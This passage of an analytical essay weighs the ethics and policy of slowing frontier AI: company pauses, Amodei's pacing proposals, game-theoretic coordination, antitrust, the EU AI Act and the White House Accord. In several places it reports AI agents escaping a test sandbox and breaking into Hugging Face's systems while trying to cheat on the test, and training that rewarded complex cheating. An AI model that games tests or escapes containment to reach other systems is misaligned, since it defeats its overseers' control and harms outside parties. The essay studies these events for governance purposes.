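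Barnett also finds the impersonal case for delay weak and uncertain. One reason for doubt is that AIs that replaced humanity might have valuable lives, so human extinction might not leave the future empty, as an asteroid could. But nobody knows whether their lives would be valuable, and that uncertainty is a poor reason to risk human extinction. Barnett calls acceleration morally acceptable "as long as it's paired with adequate safety measures", a condition that many supporters of pacing would also accept.

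Defenders of speed often say that a pause harms the people it leaves without a cure. In the online discussion, one of them compared the government to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. An opponent replied that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, since nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. The gunman comparison still has some merit, because a ban does use force to stop people who are willing to help. But it leaves out the reason for the force. If the operation might kill everybody in the hospital, the patient has no right to it, and stopping the surgeon wrongs no one. Whether a pause wrongs anyone therefore depends on the size of the risk, and the defender of speed admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

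### Jones on growth and safety spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has examined the trade-off with two models. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Houlden (2024), who explains the model for non-economists, says the answer depends on how much growth AI brings, how dangerous it is, and how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. If a tenfold rise in income makes a comfortable person only slightly happier, it can't justify much risk of death. Longer lives lose their value more slowly, so the tolerable risk rises sharply when Jones assumes that AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom likewise finds that the case for speed depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

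The second model is about how much to spend on making AI safer. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that in most of the cases considered, spending at least 1 per cent of national output every year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. In an earlier draft, Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

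A purely person-affecting view therefore supports large safety budgets as well as haste, and in Bostrom's basic model the budgets matter more. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once, and people can expect about 700 more years of life. If it removes 10 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait nine years, and people can expect about 910. If it removes 50 per cent a year, the best wait is less than four years, and people can expect about 1,230. Governments could pay for such research out of taxes without forbidding anyone to build anything, although it is far from certain that money alone would produce such fast progress.

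## Slowing down by company choice: the pacing proposals of 2026

Companies can slow AI without waiting for legislation. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each held back some of their work, and their leaders asked the rest of the industry to do the same. This is the easiest route to justify because a company that slows its own work doesn't force anyone to do anything. Problems arise when one company has to slow alone, or when all of them slow together and a few executives end up deciding how soon everyone else gets the benefits of AI.

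### From the July break-in to the autumn proposals

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, on computers that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. One team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled the first security alarm in July did not understand what those signs meant.

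On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own written policy required a pause. With the new safeguards, parts of training need about 20 per cent more computing.

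So OpenAI kept a promise it had made in advance, but the sacrifice was limited because work on customers' products continued during the pause, and Astra was on the market by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, and that agreement might be hard to reach. Later that month, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributed this second pause to another escape, on 20 September.

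### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the fullest case for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage but could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group of agents could take over computers across the internet. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents, so he wanted every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

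His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic committed to this step at once. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside organisations, including METR, though it can ask them to delay publication.

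The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

The Toda Peace Institute, responding in June to an earlier essay by Amodei, had already objected to relying on a coalition of democracies. If the danger is worldwide, people outside the coalition bear it too, so the institute wanted a body with broader legitimacy, working with the United Nations, to hold the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This is a strong objection to any claim that democracies may set the acceptable risk for everyone. It is a weaker objection to democracies restraining their own companies, because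 slowing an American company reduces the danger to people in other countries even if nobody consulted them.

### What the extra time is for

People have called for a slowdown since at least 2023, but Amodei thinks the early calls made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He writes that studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers can observe these faults and test remedies. Amodei believes that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

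This is a claim about how fast safety research will progress, which matters most in Bostrom's timing model. In that model, with the actual death rate and a starting risk of 20 per cent, a two-year wait is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk by a little over one percentage point. A slowdown also does less harm than the full delay the model assumes, since current AI remains in use and keeps improving. Amodei acknowledges that delay does harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

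The proposal's weak point is that companies may not have enough time to slow down. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they slowed by one or two years, they would lose that lead unless China also slowed or fell further behind. Amodei proposes tightening the controls that keep advanced chips out of China and stopping Chinese developers from using data centres abroad or copying American models. His plan for restraint at home therefore depends partly on coercing people elsewhere, and some of the harm falls on Chinese patients and firms who lose access to better AI.

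### Waiting periods and other measures

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
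3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

The speed limit is the newest of these ideas. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports a proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable.

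Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November until at least January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and began moving over a hundred more. It will not make new frontier models generally available until it has better filters against misuse. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei said no incident prompted the training delay. Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, and the company could end them at any time.

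The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants the law to impose. If safety requires 60 days, Anthropic falls short of its own standard. It can still consistently ask for more from a law than it does voluntarily, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals, while a law would make them all wait. But it cannot consistently present the 14 days as adequate.

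Amodei opposes a complete stop or pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Although a worldwide stop may be infeasible, Anthropic could stop but does not want to.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that wanting to empower people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

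A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model assigns to each word that actually comes next, and *L* is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, then perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He admitted that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

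Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also objects to basing a limit on the measure. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Companies could also game it, and a cap would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. That shift could be dangerous. OpenAI says reinforcement learning rewarded complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the main model in the July break-in.

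In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much such a cap could achieve. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best models did overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably achieve less, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't limit.

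A flawed measure can still be useful alongside others, and both companies were willing to share data that they normally keep secret. The larger problem is the lack of institutions to set and enforce limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman name no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. They say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI likewise said in 2023 that people around the world should decide the bounds democratically, but it admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this, and three and a half years later there still isn't one.

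### The assurance problem

A company that slows alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals without making the world much safer. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

Game theorists call one version of this difficulty an assurance problem. Each side would cooperate if it were confident that the others would, but not otherwise. The table below illustrates this for two firms, using invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Firm A, and the second is its value to Firm B.

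| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A does better by slowing too, since 4 is more than 3. If B races, A does better by racing. Both firms prefer slowing together to racing together, yet they can get stuck in the race because neither trusts the other. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is the better choice for A when

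4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

More firms make the problem harder. Suppose there are five, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races. Each firm must then be at least two-thirds confident that the other four will all slow. If those four choose independently, it must think each is more than 90 per cent likely to slow.

Embedded evaluators help because they let each firm see what the others are doing. Small first steps also help. If the delay is only two weeks, so that slowing alone is worth 1 to a firm instead of 0, the confidence it needs that others will slow too drops from two-thirds to one-half. This is the best argument for Anthropic's 14-day wait, which adds little safety by itself but lets a company show good faith without giving up much.

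But the situation may be worse than an assurance problem. If overtaking a slower rival is worth 5 instead of 3, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does best by racing whatever the other does, and trust no longer helps. Only a penalty for racing can change the outcome, and a penalty of more than one point brings back the assurance problem. In either situation, companies have an incentive to say that they would slow if others did, so their statements are poor evidence of which one they face. Parekh reports that several leading executives, including Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the detailed proposals.

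Amodei seems to expect at least one company to cheat. He writes that a single defection could put the public at risk even if most companies operate safely, and that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. If so, voluntary slowing is useful mainly as preparation for law, because it shows that the measures are workable and gives legislators something to copy. He says competition can also help, because when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies often take more interest in it. The only evidence he gives is his own hiring experience.

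### An agreement among rivals

The obvious way to provide assurance is for the companies to agree, but American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and a pact to limit output is a classic example. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

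Subscribers have no right to have their chatbots improve as fast as possible. Any one company may decide to make a slower or safer product, and customers who dislike this can go elsewhere. If all the companies agree to slow down, customers lose that option. Subscribers can therefore accept that each company may slow down on its own and still object to an agreement among all of them.

A limit that stops only the leaders gives smaller firms time to catch up. Expensive safeguards put them at a disadvantage, because a rich company can absorb a 20 per cent increase in computing more easily than a new one. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which protects small firms until they become serious competitors. The public gains most if the agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe, but loses if the companies use their safety meetings to divide the market or keep prices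 high. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may have had different work in mind. Companies can share a method for detecting deception without agreeing to limit anything, but an agreement to limit the speed of development comes much closer to what the law forbids. Kaplan describes OpenAI's plan as one in which each company would adopt common limits on its own. That resembles parallel decisions more than a pact, although the plaintiffs in the lawsuit argue that even public endorsements go too far.

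In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks until the US government takes the lead. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most of those who answered also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

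Guidance looks better by the test of necessity. If regulators can tell companies in advance which safety agreements are lawful, an exemption gives up more of the public's protection than the aim requires. If guidance isn't enough to allow a meaningful limit on the pace of development, a legislature could approve a specific agreement with published terms and an end date. Customers would still lose some choice, but the decision would be made by legislators they can vote out.

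### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks the companies should not set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his conscience, since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also thinks that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to adopt practices it already has, and that the company can revise them when they hinder it.

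Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the state requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company don't have that state power behind them. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the industry's funders pay them the same salaries as its engineers, they are not independent. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

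Amodei's second essay answers part of this by calling for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is hard to describe as self-regulation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an otherwise critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions would burden the industry, and a company that wanted only a shield from regulation would have argued for the opposite.

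Self-interest also does not make a proposal wrong. A brewery may call for inspections of all breweries because it hopes to ruin a dirtier competitor, but the inspections are still a good idea. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much harm. Karpf could take the rise as confirmation, but it would also be good news if safety and profit coincided in this case.

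Motives matter when nobody else can check what a company is doing. An executive who decides in private that a model is safe enough has a fortune at stake in that decision, and the people who bear the risk cannot remove him. Karpf is right about this. Anthropic's terms for admitting METR are better than he feared in one respect, since the company cannot veto what METR publishes. But they do not answer his central point, because Anthropic offered the access and could withdraw it.

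This leaves open what a company should do before a new law exists. Karpf thinks regulators could enforce existing laws more aggressively, but even if they did, companies would still have to decide each week whether to start another training run. Slowing down in the meantime is better than not doing so, unless it persuades legislators that they no longer need to act. So far the voluntary measures seem to have helped official efforts more than replaced them, since the White House Accord of September recommends similar steps to the whole industry.

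### Whether to slow when rivals do not

Companies that keep racing often say that a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. Suppose a careful firm's system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20 per cent chance, and that only the first system built matters. The risk is 20 per cent if the careful firm drops out, but 15 per cent if it stays in and has an even chance of winning, so staying in seems better for everyone.

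This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that whoever wins can prevent the other system from doing harm. If both systems come into use and their risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, and the careful firm has increased it by taking part. The second is that the careful firm does not make its rival hurry. Once competition pushes the rival's risk above 30 per cent, the average risk in the race exceeds the 20 per cent risk if the careful firm stays out. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's effort to lead induces others to race to superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall.

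Rights theorists have a further objection, which holds even if the firm's arithmetic is correct. A haulage company may not send out lorries with failing brakes just because its competitors do, even if its own brakes are slightly better. The people on the road have a claim against each company that endangers them. On this view, a developer that cannot control a model must stop working on it, whatever its rivals are doing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less strict, and allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones.

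A company's obligation is different when it could proceed safely with its own model and would be slowing down to hold back the whole field. Slowing down alone may achieve nothing, and fairness does not usually require people to do their share of a joint task when nobody else has joined. How much the company is obliged to slow down depends on how much its restraint would accomplish and how long it can delay without serious harm to itself. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay suggest that a leading developer can withstand a delay of at least some weeks.

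Even if a firm is morally permitted to keep pace with its rivals, it still has to try to end the race. It can support a law that would bind it, let outsiders verify what it does, and announce exactly how much it would slow down if named competitors did the same. The firm loses almost nothing if they refuse the offer, and if it never makes one, it does not know that they would have refused.

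## Regulating step by step: the EU AI Act and the White House Accord

A company that wants rules to bind its rivals needs a government to make them. By December 2026 the European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, while the United States had the Accord, a set of promises that six companies had signed at the White House. Both are modest compared with a ban or a treaty, and many of their supporters expect to add to them later. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is wise to reform in small steps.

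### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce their models' risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more.

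A fine of three per cent of a company's annual sales equals about eleven days of sales. The Act bases the fine on the previous year's sales, so a company that has since grown tenfold would lose roughly one day's sales at its current rate. A developer in a close race might willingly pay that for a month's lead. The threat of losing the European market is much more serious.

The first test of these powers concerns models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in the summer, which got into other organisations' computers. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the office wants to know whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic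 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. But the Act also makes developers of the most powerful models responsible for risks that arise from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk. The summer's incidents showed that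 an unreleased model can hurt people outside the laboratory, which weakens the case for the exemption.

The EU's authority to set the Act's conditions is about as legitimate as any authority, because an elected parliament and the member states' governments adopted the Act, and it applies only to developers who choose to offer their models in the EU. This is true even though most of the companies it coerces are American and had no vote on it. Europeans bear part of the burden if developers release products there late, while people elsewhere benefit from any extra safety without sharing that burden. A large fine for the summer's incidents would be harder to justify, because a company could fairly complain about being punished under a reading of the law that many lawyers rejected at the time. The Commission could avoid most of this unfairness by announcing the broader reading now and imposing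 fines only for later tests.

### What six companies promised in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

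The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
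| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had completed a single examination.

The commitments are voluntary and create no new legal duties, though Trump called them "morally binding". Promises are morally binding, and breaking a public one damages a company's reputation. But the person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it. If the companies made their promise to the president, a president who lost interest could release them, regardless of what the people at risk want.

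The signatories and the administration already disagree about what the accord is for. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treats the job as done. The accord mentions that laws may eventually make sense. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, possibly for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the order could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Reform theorists disagree largely about whether small measures tend to grow in this way.

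### The case for small steps

Karl Popper made the classic case for gradual reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the piecemeal engineer, who changes one institution at a time, with the utopian engineer, who rebuilds society to a blueprint. Piecemeal reformers can compare the result with what they expected and correct a mistake before it does much damage. Reformers who change everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result. A blueprint also takes so long to carry out that the leaders will be tempted to silence anyone who complains. And people find it easier to agree that something is an evil than to agree on an ideal, which fits Sen's view that reformers can rank feasible options without an ideal.

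In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus also argued that people understand social arrangements similar to their own fairly well, but that their predictions become less reliable as the arrangements become less familiar. A reformer who rejects a sure improvement nearby to pursue a distant ideal is therefore giving up something known for something close to a guess. Governments have long placed supervisors inside banks, so they have some idea of what happens when they place auditors inside AI companies. Nobody has comparable evidence about how a world authority with a monopoly on superintelligence would behave after twenty years.

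Amodei gave a practitioner's version of these arguments in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic feared that laws written before the dangers had taken shape would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. It therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Now that the risks have arrived, he wants a regime like the US Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI becomes more like nuclear material than aeroplanes, but he does not want us to "get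 ahead of ourselves".

Amodei's ladder has the virtues that Popper and Gaus look for, since each step depends on evidence from the one before. Its main weakness, as he acknowledges, is that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that even the measures now under way are at least a year behind the technology.

Gaus's argument faces a further difficulty with AI because it assumes that reformers can choose to stay close to the familiar present. If AI is about to transform the economy and the balance of military power, leaving the rules alone will also lead to a distant, unfamiliar society. Ignorance about such societies is then a problem for every option, including doing nothing.

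### When an improvement makes things worse

Simmons replies to Sen that a change can reduce injustice today and still prevent a just arrangement later. A weak auditing law could do this by creating a profession of lenient auditors, who would then lobby against a stricter law.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is no longer generally the best policy. A step in the right direction, such as fixing one fault while another remains, can therefore do immediate harm.

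Suppose a monopoly makes paint and pollutes a river. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage to the river, and buyers value the *n*th tonne at 100 − *n* dollars. Counting the damage, paint is worth making only up to the thirtieth tonne. The monopoly makes 40 tonnes, because making more would lower its profit. If the government breaks it up, competing firms will make 80. The net benefit to society from *Q* tonnes is 30*Q* − *Q*<sup>2</sup>/2, so the breakup turns a gain of $400 into a loss of $800. Competition does harm here as long as nobody controls the pollution, even though it is usually good for the public.

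The theorem means that gradualists cannot assume that fixing one fault at a time will add up to progress. It offers little support for grand plans either. The philosopher Jacob Barrett argues in *Social Reform in a Complex World* (2020) that because institutions interact, solving immediate problems may set back justice in the long run, but the same interactions make it impossible to plan a reliable route to a distant ideal. He proposes working on immediate problems while also improving society's ability to find and solve problems of injustice over time.

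This suggests judging any small step by whether it leaves people better able to notice mistakes and take the next step. The EU's requests for information do fairly well, since the Commission learns what it needs to revise its rules. The accord does less well because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of its four layers requires anyone to tell Congress or the public what the auditors found.

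American states do well on the same test, because one state can try a rule and others can copy it or avoid its mistakes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that bills in five states share their main priorities with international approaches and that their core elements are inspiring a possible federal bill. Hashim points out in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each state law also gives more leverage to people who want tougher federal rules. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is therefore an unusually risky kind of reform, because it may put a decent rule in place everywhere while ending the process that would have produced a better one.

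### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. In several places the draft was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in his essay that month.

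Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

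Requiring a court's approval is defensible. A president who could suspend models at will could punish companies for their politics, and Amodei had asked for protection against that. The requirement that an attack be "imminent" is harder to defend. If evaluators concluded that a model had a 5 per cent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people within three years, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths, a hundred times the bill's threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that no attack was imminent.

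The evaluators are another weak point. In his essay, Amodei suggested using either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Under the draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, the same problem as in the paint factory example. Competition would help if customers wanted strict evaluations, but without licensing it rewards the most lenient evaluators.

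Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than under present law, and that it could forestall stronger regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

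Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's proposals written as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill. But a draft from the company best known for wanting regulation shows Congress what that company would settle for, and Mowshowitz thought the terms were bad even as a compromise.

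Sen's method requires comparing Anthropic's draft with all the feasible options, including the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and the rules in several states that the draft would have displaced. A gradualist might defend Anthropic by saying that a weak law that passes is better than a strong one that fails, but that compares the draft only with having no law. Somebody who rejects every theory of ideal justice could therefore still have rejected the draft. Simmons's concern about later steps adds to the case against it.

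When Amodei's essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In October, people complained that its rules were too lax. Both complaints could be true, because a law can hold back newcomers while requiring little of the leading companies, which then have a reason to defend it against anything stricter.

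Other federal proposals have had similar trouble with preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override would do more harm than the rest of the bill would do good. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI framework for specifying preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the regime would depend on.

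Preemption can take effect on the day a president signs a bill, while a competent body of evaluators may take years to build. In the meantime, people would lose the protection of state laws with nothing to replace it. Congress could prevent this by leaving state laws in force until the federal evaluators are at work, or by setting a national minimum that states may exceed. A company that says it accepts preemption only for the sake of one consistent national standard has little reason to oppose the first option.

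### The risk that people bear in the meantime

Gradual reform leaves some of the danger in place while it proceeds, and the danger may be growing. Suppose that more capable models multiply the yearly risk of catastrophe by *g*, and that each year's reforms remove a fraction *r* of it. The risk falls from one year to the next only if

*g*(1 − *r*) < 1, which means *r* > 1 − 1/*g*.

If the risk would otherwise double every year, each year's reforms must remove more than half of it for the risk to fall. If it would otherwise grow by 50 per cent a year and reforms remove a quarter of it each year, a risk of 1 per cent rises to about 1.6 per cent after four years, even though the reformers succeed every time.

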